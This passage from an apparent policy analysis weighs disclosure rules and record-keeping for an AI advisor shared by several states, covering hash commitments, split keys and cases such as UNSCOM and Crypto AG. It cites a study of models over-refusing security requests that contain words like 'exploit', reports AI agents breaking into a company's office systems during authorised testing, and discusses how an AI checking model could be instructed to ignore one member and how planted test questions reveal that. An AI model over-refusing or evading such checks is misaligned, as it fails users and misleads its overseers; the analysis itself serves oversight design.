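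The finders in both cases wanted others to know of the danger, as with tear lines, whereas A would report nothing about its radar question. The cases are therefore useful evidence about how warnings spread and how long details stay secret, but almost no evidence about whether staged disclosure deters misuse.

The choice of first recipient still affects the risk of misuse. Glasswing usually told the owner of the faulty software first. The encryption findings went first to a government whose main technical agency both breaks codes and protects networks. In principle, that agency could exploit a weakness while deciding when to warn others about it. The equivalent in the radar example would be telling C how to blind B's radars and letting C decide when to tell B. The advisor should warn B directly, at the same time as it tells any other member.

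A treaty might not be enough to guarantee this if one member hosts the advisor. According to a notice accompanying Anthropic's June announcement, the US government has issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A host could use similar powers to cut off the other members. A law giving its intelligence agency a first look at significant findings, like the one the NSA is considering, would do damage that is harder to notice, because the advisor would appear to work normally while one member read the most valuable answers before the others. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would run the project day to day, so the other founders should insist on a legal exemption from such laws before they start using the advisor.

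## Who keeps the sealed answers and how the other members can check

Every hybrid rule leaves some questions and answers in a sealed record, at least for a time. The keeper is the person, body or system that holds this record and is allowed to read it. If the keeper can lose or rewrite A's radar question, then q, the chance that the others recognise the misuse, falls towards zero, however carefully the members drafted their rule. If the keeper leaks the record, it exposes A's battery formula and the weak points in A's grid. Members therefore need to know that the record is complete and unaltered, and that nobody has read it without permission.

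### Four possible keepers

A neutral secretariat is the most familiar choice, and its permanent staff can build expertise over many years. An official who has read defence questions since the advisor began work is more likely than a newcomer to notice that three routine-looking questions about radar are related.

A rotating panel of officials from the members would suit governments that trust their own people more than any international staff. It also has no long-serving director for a spy to recruit. If one member held the record for a year at a time, A could save its radar question for its own turn. A joint panel avoids that problem, but rotation still adds readers because former panellists remember what they read. With the 1% yearly risk per reader assumed earlier, ten permanent readers have a 39% chance of a leak within five years. If ten new readers replace them every year and the old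 ones remain as risky as before, the chance is 78%.

Members could instead encrypt the record and divide the key among themselves, so nobody can read an answer until enough of them agree. This works well for answers they expect never to open, but B gets no warning of anything in the record while it stays locked.

An AI reader, such as the second model that checks the advisor's summaries, could examine every answer and report only whether a member had broken a rule. No official would learn where A's grid is weak. However, B could not verify a report that A had broken no rule, and whoever controls the reader's instructions could tell it to ignore one member. The secretariat could test the reader by planting hostile questions under each member's name. A reader that normally catches 90% of such questions would miss three in a row only once in 1,000 tries, so three misses under A's name would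 be strong evidence of tampering. The test works only if the reader cannot distinguish planted questions from real ones.

### The secretariat as a vault

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation handling sensitive information should resemble a bank vault more than a conveyor belt. They describe its work in three steps:

1. It receives and protects the information. A government may brief a few officials in person and leave papers in a safe, or send large files through a secure computer system. The organisation decides who may read them and punishes unauthorised disclosure.
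2. It vets the information. Its experts compare the material with other sources and judge whether it is accurate. The World Trade Organization needed specialists in economics and company behaviour for this work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency added experts in satellite images.
3. It shares its findings. It may publish conclusions without the sensitive details, or write a full version for a few readers and a redacted one for everybody else.

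A shared advisor would improve the first step. Governments rarely submit evidence against themselves or their friends, but the advisor would send every answer to the vault automatically, including A's radar answer.

Carnegie and Carson found that sensitive information rarely leaked from the organisations they studied. The officials they interviewed credited a culture of secrecy, small offices with narrow tasks, and showing material only to a short list of approved staff. Secrecy did not have to be perfect. One interviewee said member states expected a few governments known for computer espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems, but the protections still kept out almost everyone else.

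That is reassuring about careless or disgruntled staff but much less so about spies, who keep what they read secret. It also does little to reassure A if the few governments that get in include its main rivals. One organisation in the study, which arbitrates disputes between foreign investors and governments, ended up with weaker confidentiality rules after leaks and a crisis of legitimacy.

A vault also needs a reputation for neutrality. According to Carnegie and Carson, this depends partly on technical skill and partly on the staff's nationality, the body's location and its voting rules. They found that organisations often adopted confidentiality systems long after the need arose, usually following a political shock, because governments and officials preferred existing arrangements. Members who share an advisor should therefore set up the vault before anyone asks the advisor a question.

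### Proving that nobody changed an answer

Even an honest secretariat may have to prove that it has not altered a file. A commitment, the short published code mentioned in connection with Project Glasswing, allows it to do so. For the radar answer, the procedure would be:

1. The advisor puts A's name, the date, the question and the full answer into one file.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and keeps that number secret.
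3. It runs the file through a hash function, a public calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code, often 64 characters long. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and with a sound function nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same code.
4. It sends the code and a serial number to all five members the same day.
5. When a reader opens the file a year later, the reader repeats the calculation. If the result matches the code that B has held all year, nobody has changed the file since the advisor sent out the code.

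The random number prevents guessing. Without it, C could calculate the codes for thousands of likely short exchanges about A's battery and look for a match. The advisor should also include the previous code in each new calculation. Removing or inserting an old entry would then change every later code, and the members could detect the change.

### Splitting the key

A commitment doesn't keep the file secret, so the advisor also encrypts the file and divides the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a key. It works because it takes three points to determine a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx².

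Suppose the key is 7. The advisor chooses a curve whose height at x = 0 is 7, such as y = 7 + 3x + 2x², and gives each member the height at one other point.

| Member | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Height | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |

B, C and D can recover the key from 21, 34 and 51. The gaps between their numbers are 13 and 17, so the gap grows by 4 at each step. The earlier gaps must then be 9 and 5, which gives a height of 12 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 0, and that 7 is the key. Any other three members can do the same. Two members cannot, because curves through their two points can have many different heights at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two members learn nothing about the key from their pieces.

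The number of pieces required is a political choice because it determines who can read another member's secrets and who can keep the record closed.

| Pieces needed to open an answer | Smallest group that can read any member's secrets | Smallest group that can block an opening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If opening an answer takes three of the five key pieces, A and two friends could block the opening of the radar answer by withholding theirs. The same three could also combine their pieces in private and read the answer about the weak points in B's grid. Members can prevent this private reading by adding a second lock and giving its key to the secretariat, which would have to publish a notice of every opening. They should also use a new key for each answer, so that opening the radar file does not expose A's battery research.

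Splitting protects against theft only if the members look after their pieces. Suppose each member has a 10% chance a year of losing its pieces to an intruder. If these thefts are independent, the chance that an intruder obtains at least three members' pieces within a year is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keeper with equally good security. But stolen pieces accumulate, so over ten years the chance rises to 77%, which is worse than the single keeper's 65%. If the members replace all the pieces every year, so that old pieces can't be combined with new ones, the ten-year chance falls to about 8%.

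### What commitments and split keys cannot prove

Neither method proves that the advisor logged every question. A commitment protects a file only from the moment the advisor sends out the code. If the advisor answered A off the record, no code or serial number would be missing, and A would be unlikely to complain.

The methods also cannot prove that nobody read the question and answer before the file was encrypted. The computers that run the advisor must handle both before they can encrypt them. Whoever controls those computers may be able to make copies, and every later check would still succeed.

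Members can narrow these gaps with physical checks. They could place jointly built equipment on the datacentre's connections to count the messages going in and out, then compare the count with the log, though an operator inside the building might get around this check. Members could also compare the computing power used with what the logged questions should need. If the advisor answers 1,000 similar questions a day, one hidden question adds only 0.1%, which nobody would notice, but a hidden project on the scale of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem would be much easier to see.

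### Inspectors who carried hidden antennas

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), set up after the 1991 Gulf War to oversee the elimination of Iraq's banned weapons, shows how a powerful contributor can use a neutral body without telling the people who run it. In March 1996, UNSCOM began sending pictures from cameras at distant Iraqi sites to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons.

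UNSCOM's leaders knew about a separate operation that listened to the radio traffic Iraq used to hide its weapons from inspectors. According to Gellman's sources, American officials added the secret channel because they did not want to depend on a multinational body for access. They did not tell Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish head of UNSCOM, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, but the CIA notified the American deputy who served under both. The officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control and decided that discovery was unlikely enough to go ahead.

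The account relies on documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found any antennas. A White House spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, acknowledged the United States had gathered intelligence. He said everything it did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether information had been withheld from UNSCOM.

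The Arms Control Association thought reports of spying published earlier that year might already have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Iraq had stopped cooperating by then, so the reports were not the only cause of UNSCOM's troubles. A UN panel then recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

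Members that share an advisor should adopt the same policy for the secretariat, and extend it to the people who install and repair the equipment. UNSCOM's director of operations clashed repeatedly with the engineer who designed the relays, because the engineer disclosed so little about the work. Washington eventually recalled the director. A secretariat is not neutral in practice if it cannot inspect its own machines or protect an official who asks about them.

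### A neutral address in Switzerland

A neutral host offers less protection than it seems to. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made encryption machines. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), described how American agencies and the German intelligence service became the company's joint owners in 1970. Some of the machines it exported had encryption weak enough for the owners to break. More than 120 countries bought its equipment, according to the German broadcaster DW. The buyers included South American dictatorships that did not know the CIA owned the company, as the National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) reported.

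Switzerland's foreign intelligence service began to learn the truth in the autumn of 1993. It kept the operation secret and gathered technical details so that it could read the weakened messages too, which it later did with American consent. According to the partial English translation in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), only the head of the service and at most two other employees knew the secret at any one time. Swiss police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it. The intelligence service told no defence minister until 2019.

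A host that discovers a hidden weakness in a shared advisor may likewise exploit it. The Crypto AG case is also relevant to split keys. The theft calculation assumed that each member's security fails independently, but if three members store their pieces on equipment from the same compromised supplier, one weakness could expose all three.

The Swiss government did better than Crypto AG's foreign buyers. The committee assumes that the company never sold it weak machines, and stresses that Swiss officials could inspect the designs or influence them. Another Swiss manufacturer did sell insecure equipment to federal agencies, though officials eventually found and fixed the flaw. Using a domestic supplier therefore doesn't guarantee security. The advisor's members would own it jointly, so they could insist on a right of inspection that Crypto AG's foreign customers never had. They should buy their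 storage equipment from different suppliers and let engineers from every member examine the advisor's hardware and code.

### An intrusion through the office software

Outsiders can also reach a keeper through systems that people don't think of as part of the vault. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software made by other companies. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic had authorised outside researchers to test its systems for flaws.

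Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it had not reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the exposed records did include some business contacts and basic account details. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days attacking the company's own software without success. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

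The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was, and each has a commercial reason for its version. By both accounts, the intruders reached ordinary office systems but not the best-protected material. That would still be a serious loss for a secretariat, because a transcript of a meeting about "A's radar question" would reveal the subject without anyone opening the sealed file, and salary records could help a spy choose which reader to bribe. Staff who handle the record should discuss it only on a system with no connection to payroll, calendars or sales software.

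### When the host also has the votes

All these risks increase if one member runs the datacentre and can win most votes alone, as the United States could under Forethought's proposal. If A is the host, it may be able to ask its radar question without creating an entry, and to read everyone else's questions before the advisor seals them. The disclosure rule would then bind B, C, D and E but not A. A could also use its majority to appoint the secretariat's director or replace the keeper.

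The host can cut off access too. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, after the US export controls of June 2026, Anthropic said it would disable the two affected models for all customers. If the only copy of the sealed record were on the host's territory, a similar order could stop a dispute before anyone had opened a file. Every member should therefore hold a complete encrypted copy that none of them can read alone.

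Each of the five members should hold one piece of the key, regardless of its voting share. If pieces were allotted in proportion to votes and a majority of pieces opened the record, a member with 52% of the votes could read everything alone. Any change to the keeper should need the consent of all five. That would let one member block a useful reform, but it would also stop the host from rewriting the rule after asking a hostile question.

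No single keeper can do the whole job safely, so the members should divide it. The AI reader would check each answer before the advisor seals it, and would flag suspected misuse. The secretariat would study the flagged answers and those chosen by lottery. To open any of them, it would need pieces of the key from three members. Those members' computers could release the pieces automatically once the entry number had appeared in the public log. Officials from the members would serve as witnesses in particular cases instead of taking turns reading the whole record. The host should have no veto over appointments to the secretariat, and the host's officials should maintain the log only with engineers from other members present.

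This arrangement makes it hard to tamper with the record after the advisor has sealed it, but members still need physical inspection to confirm that questions reach the record. If a host refuses inspection, the other members should assume that the rule does not apply to it and keep their most sensitive questions away from the advisor.

### Records that must stay sealed for years

A keeper may have to protect an answer for decades, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 suggest encryption that is safe today may not last that long. If an adversary has already copied the encrypted record, re-encrypting the keeper's copy with a newer method would not protect the stolen one. Commitments are easier to maintain because, if experts begin to doubt a hash function, the secretariat can publish new codes made with a better function before anybody learns to forge the old codes.

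For the most sensitive answers, the members could split the text itself instead of encrypting it and splitting the key. With Shamir's method, two pieces reveal nothing about the text, however powerful computers become. Each piece is as long as the original, but 10,000 pages a day would add only about 11 gigabytes a year to each member's store. Couriers would have to deliver the pieces by hand, because a spy who recorded three of them in transit might be able to decrypt them later.

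Members could also reduce the danger by destroying old answers, but this may create other risks. Between 2011 and 2014, Switzerland's intelligence service destroyed correspondence with foreign partners that its rules required it to keep. The oversight committee concluded that destroying files was not an effective way to protect sources, because officials who no longer know about a source may expose it by accident. Members could keep the commitments permanently and delete their pieces of the key only after the time for complaints had passed. Once three of the five members had deleted theirs, nobody could open the answer, though no member could prove that it had not kept a copy.

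## The rules compared on one worked example

This section applies each disclosure rule to A's question about blinding B's radars, using the same values as before: a gain of 10 a month for up to 12 months, a penalty of 100 and a discount of 2% a month. Recognising misuse here means understanding it and being able to prove it. Calculations that need a fixed recognition rate use 80% for people who read the full answer. All these values are illustrative, so the ranking of the rules matters more than any single result.

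### A's calculation under each rule

Under full confidentiality, A expects to gain 120 and face no penalty, so a larger penalty would make no difference.

Immediate publication reverses this. As calculated earlier, it cuts A's gain to about 1, and the expected penalty is about 80.

With a six-month embargo, A gains 10 × 6 = 60 before the advisor publishes the answer. The expected penalty at that point is 0.8 × 100 / 1.02^6, or about 71, so the embargo narrowly deters A. It fails if the others' chance of recognising the misuse drops below 68%.

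Summaries alone do not deter A if the others can suspect misuse but not prove it. A can deny everything, keep using the answer and gain the full 120. Suppose that, with probability 0.8, suspicion leads to protests and lost trade that reduce A's payoff by 20. The expected penalty is then only 16. To deter A, the penalty for suspicion would have to exceed 150, which is harsher than the penalty for proven misuse, and few governments would impose that on suspicion alone.

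The result changes if a suspicious member can have the full answer opened. Suppose a neutral reader opens it at month 2 and the members recognise the misuse with probability q. A has gained 20 by then and pays a discounted penalty of 96. If they miss it, A gains 120. The rule deters A when

20 × q + 120 × (1 − q) < 96 × q

which requires q to be above about 0.61.

Members of a compartment see the answer on the first day, so A gains nothing if they recognise the misuse and report it. The condition is 120 × (1 − q) < 100 × q, where q is the probability that they do both, so q must exceed about 0.55. If they recognise the misuse 80% of the time, they must report at least 68% of the cases they recognise.

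Disclosure on dispute performs poorly because suspicion arises late. If suspicion first arises at month 8, A has already gained 80 and the penalty's value to A has fallen to 85, so q must be about 0.96. This assumes that somebody complains, which governments with similar powers have seldom done.

If AI helps A exploit the answer three times as fast, so that g is 30, several rules stop working. Under the six-month embargo, A gains 180 and faces an expected penalty of only 71. The right to open an answer at month 2 needs a q of about 0.91. The compartment needs a q of about 0.78, so insiders who recognise the misuse 80% of the time would have to report 98% of the cases they recognise. Under disclosure on dispute, A collects 240 by month 8, so even certain recognition cannot deter it. Immediate publication still works, because A gains only 3.

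The closest published model, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), gives a lower threshold. In it, two countries agree to pause advanced AI development, but either may secretly resume. In one example, a country that resumes gains 0.7 if its rival finds out too late to respond and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time. The country is therefore deterred if the chance of timely detection is above 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. The compartment's threshold has the same form, 120 / (120 + 100), but is higher because A could gain more from successful misuse than it would lose from exposed misuse. Gan's payoffs are also invented, so the two examples agree only in method.

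Gan warns that all these thresholds may be enough to deter a calculating country but do little to protect its rival if it goes ahead anyway. At 32% detection, 68% of secret advances would still succeed. A compartment that only just deters A would miss the misuse 45% of the time if A miscalculated. B might reasonably want a rule that catches 90% of hostile questions, even though 55% is enough to deter a well-informed A.

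### Whether insiders would report

Employee surveys suggest that the 68% reporting rate is near the highest that people reach in practice. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) found that, across 42 countries, a median of 72% of employees who had seen misconduct reported it. Of those who reported it, 46% said they suffered retaliation. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which drew on more than 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, found that half of those who witness misconduct do not report it.

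With 80% recognition, the first figure gives a q of 0.58, just enough to deter A at the lower rate of gain. The second gives 0.40, which is well short. Neither survey is about governments, and people who answer surveys may exaggerate how often they speak up. An official who accuses an ally also risks more than a clerk who reports a false expense claim. These figures strengthen the case for automatic complaints from the checking model.

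### Scoring secrecy for the battery and the grid

Members must also be willing to accept the rule. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an arms agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. They point to Iraq, which had no banned weapons left by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. An honest member of a shared advisor might likewise refuse a rule that exposes its power grid.

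A score can measure that exposure. Suppose the battery formula needs protection for 24 months, until A's product is on sale, and the grid's weak points need it for 12 months, until A has replaced the equipment. With four other members, full protection means 96 member-months for the battery and 48 for the grid. The score is the share of those member-months in which the member does not have the full answer.

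The six-month embargo keeps the battery formula from four members for six months, which is 24 of 96 member-months, or 25%. It scores 50% for the grid, but the weak points are public for the last six months of the repairs. A compartment of A, C and D keeps both answers from B and E throughout, so it scores 50% for each answer. If C and D have ten readers between them, each with a 1% yearly chance of leaking, there is an 18% chance that the battery formula leaks outside the compartment within two years.

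| Disclosure rule | Lowest q that deters A, at a gain of 10 a month | Lowest q, at 30 a month | Battery protected | Grid protected | What the others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidentiality | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| Immediate publication | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% | Everything |
| Six-month embargo | 68% | Cannot deter | 25% | 50% | Nothing at first, then everything |
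| Summaries alone | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 100% | 100% | The subject |
| Summaries with a right to open the answer at month 2 | 61% | 91% | 100% | 100% | The subject; a neutral reader sees a few full answers |
| Compartment of A, C and D | 55% | 78% | 50% | 50% | C and D learn everything, B and E nothing |
| Disclosure on dispute, from month 8 | 96% | Cannot deter | 100% | 100% | Nothing, unless a search finds misuse |

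The score covers only the full text, so it overrates summaries, which can still reveal the direction of A's research. If entries are short and name only the general field, they reveal little, and summaries with a right to open the answer have the best balance of any single rule at the lower rate of gain. At the higher rate, the 91% threshold is hard to reach. The compartment's 78% is more realistic, but the compartment gives up half the secrecy and shares the radar method with two more states.

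### Three combined rules

US bond trading already uses a combined rule. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, publishes many individual trades as soon as it receives them but hides the exact size of the largest. According to FINRA's *TRACE Reporting Timeframes*, a trade of more than $5 million in the safer class of bonds appears only as "5MM+", while daily totals include the full volumes. Complete records of each trade follow later. The *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change to Reduce the Delay Period*, from the US markets regulator, the SEC, explains that FINRA first set this delay at 18 months because the records might reveal traders' positions or strategies. A notice from the SEC (2017) set out the plan to cut the delay to six months for corporate and agency bonds.

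These traders are doing nothing wrong, so the system provides little evidence about deterrence. But it shows that an authority can publish a summary promptly, totals regularly and the full record after a delay, and can later shorten that delay without redesigning the rest.

A shared advisor could combine rules in at least three ways.

**Dated release.** All members see a short index entry on the day A asks, and a suspicious member can have the answer opened at month 2. At month 6 a neutral reader reviews every answer, and the advisor publishes all but the defensive ones, such as the one about A's grid, which stay sealed until month 24. At the lower rate of gain, publication at month 6 deters A without the index. At the higher rate, the index must expose the misuse 75% of the time to deter A. The grid is fully protected for as long as necessary, but the battery scores only 25%.

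**Immediate reader.** The second AI model checks each answer on the first day and passes suspicious ones to human readers. Everything else stays sealed permanently, and the members see only the index. Suppose the index lets the members catch, at month 2, half of the misuse the readers miss. The readers then have to recognise 18% of misuse at the lower rate of gain and 62% at the higher one. Without the index, they would have to recognise 55% and 78%.

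Under **owner first**, the advisor immediately sends the full answer to any member whose people or property it could harm. B therefore receives the radar answer on the first day. If B repairs its radars in six months, A's advantage ends then, even if B never accuses anyone. The weak step is identifying the owner. If B recognises the misuse 80% of the time when it gets the answer, the advisor must identify B correctly 64% of the time at the lower rate of gain and 89% at the higher one. D would receive the grid answer if a failure in A's grid could black out D's, so the grid scores 75%.

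| Combined rule | What has to work | How often, at a gain of 10 a month | How often, at 30 a month | Battery protected | Grid protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated release | The index exposes misuse by month 2 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Immediate reader | Readers recognise misuse on the first day | 18% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Owner first | The advisor identifies who is at risk | 64% | 89% | 100% | 75% |

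The percentages for the three rules measure performance on different tasks. Identifying which member owns a radar may be easier than deciding whether someone intends to attack it, so the owner-first rule is not necessarily the weakest. It is also the only rule of the three that lets B start repairs on the first day whenever the advisor performs its task correctly.

### How a member could game the categories

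A could exploit dated release by falsely claiming a defensive purpose, such as protecting its own radars, because defensive answers stay sealed for longer. The table shows how much A gains from the false label, assuming that readers at month 6 and month 24 recognise the misuse 80% of the time.

| Treatment of the radar question | How often the index must expose misuse, at a gain of 10 a month | At 30 a month |
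|---|---|---|
| Correct label, published at month 6 | 0% | 75% |
| False defensive label, nobody reads the answer before month 24 | 48% | 90% |
| False defensive label, but a neutral reader still reviews the answer at month 6 | 1% | 80% |

The last row ignores the small chance that publication at month 24 exposes something the reviewer missed. The review removes most of the benefit of lying, so a defensive label should extend A's seal but never delay the inspection.

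Financial markets provide good evidence that people adjust their behaviour to a disclosure threshold. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Since 2012, European Union rules have required them to tell the regulator when a position reaches 0.2% of a company's shares, and to tell the public when it reaches 0.5%. Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2017), in *Short selling below the radar*, studied German shares from November 2012 to March 2015. They looked separately at positions at their highest level so far, because an investor who had never crossed the public threshold could still keep the position secret. In the band just below that threshold, such positions were about twice as frequent as positions below their previous peak.

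The investors who avoided publication also earned better returns. The later journal article, *Flying under the radar* (2021), concluded that they wanted to stop competitors from working out their strategies. A member that keeps its questions just inside a protected category may therefore have a legitimate reason for secrecy, and avoidance alone is weak evidence of hostility. But these investors hid only from the public. The regulator still received their positions, which is how the economists could study them, and the review at month 6 fills the regulator's role for an advisor.

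Members also need a test for what counts as defensive. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which handles sensitive files on the American power grid, has had to write one. Under FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), a company that wants secrecy must mark the sensitive passages, justify the label, propose how long it should last and supply a redacted version for the public where practicable. The label lasts up to five years unless FERC renews it, and FERC can reject it at any time. Companies evidently still stretch the category, since FERC's *CEII Filing Guide* cites a "continuing concern for CEII filing abuses" and threatens to reject applications that contain mislabelled material.

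An advisor should copy the written justification and the penalty, but not FERC's treatment of expired labels. Files with expired labels stay closed until an official decides otherwise, so a busy office can keep them secret by not reviewing them.

Even a modest penalty for false labels would help. Suppose a content check catches half of them and A loses 40 each time. In the case where nobody reads the answer before month 24, the required success rate of the index falls from 48% to 34% at the lower rate of gain, but only from 90% to 84% at the higher rate.

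The check should look at what the answer enables and ignore A's stated purpose, so that A gains nothing by adding that it wants to protect its own radars. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) took this approach to requests about computer security. Experts disregarded each request's stated intent and rated its technical substance, including how much it would contribute to an attack and how much it would help a defender.

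AI models may still misjudge requests because of their wording. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer networks in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as similar requests without them. The models also refused more often when the students said they had permission. Newer models may do better, but a checker with this bias would flag A's honest questions about its grid and let through a radar question phrased as the physics of signal scattering.

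People still need to judge the hardest cases. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three security experts sorted requests into harmless, ambiguous and high-risk groups. They had to discuss the borderline ones because the answer often depended on missing details about permission and targets. A shared advisor could give an ambiguous question the shorter seal until a panel has decided, so that askers never gain by being vague.

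### Assumptions that change the ranking

The monthly gain matters most. The next table shows the highest gain at which each rule still deters A if readers recognise the misuse 80% of the time. The last column is based on a gain that starts at 10 and doubles every year as AI improves.

| Disclosure rule | Highest monthly gain at which it deters A | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure on dispute, from month 8 | 8 | Already fails |
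| Six-month embargo | 12 | After 3 months |
| Summaries with a right to open the answer at month 2 | 19 | After 11 months |
| Compartment whose insiders always report | 33 | After 21 months |
| Immediate publication | About 800 | After more than 6 years |

Gan finds a similar effect of time in agreements to pause AI. In that model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up with its rival faster the longer the pause has lasted. Catching up takes 12 months at the start but less than six months two years later, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. A disclosure rule can also weaken over time while every member obeys it, which is another reason to schedule shorter delays in advance.

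The timing of the gain can matter as much as its size. Suppose A collects 90 of its possible 120 in the first month. That is enough to defeat even a one-month embargo, and a right to open the answer at month 2 then needs a q of 97%. The compartment's threshold stays at 55%, because its members can act before A has gained anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same point about AI treaties, arguing that if members can check compliance almost in real time, a cheat has to finish something decisive within perhaps hours.

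Lowering the penalty makes the slow rules less effective first. If the penalty is 50 instead of 100, the six-month embargo no longer deters A, while the compartment needs a q of 71% and the right to open the answer needs 81%. If the penalty is 200, even disclosure on dispute deters A at a q of 57%. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) similarly argues that delayed but severe punishment can keep firms honest with their auditors even though the evidence is noisy and accumulates slowly. But a severe penalty must be credible, and it would not be if A hosted the advisor or already had a decisive lead. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, notes that some arms agreements rested on rough equality between the parties, which a lasting monopoly on AI would remove.

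Impatience has a similar effect. If A's leaders discount the future by 5% a month instead of 2%, perhaps because they face an election, the expected penalty after six months falls to just under 60 and the embargo narrowly fails. The higher rate does not affect the rules that act on the first day.

The secrecy scores depend on how long each secret matters. If A can patent its battery within six months, the embargo protects it fully and works better than the compartment. If the grid repairs take three years, the same embargo covers only a sixth of that time, and dated release leaves the weak points public for the final year unless A can get an extension.
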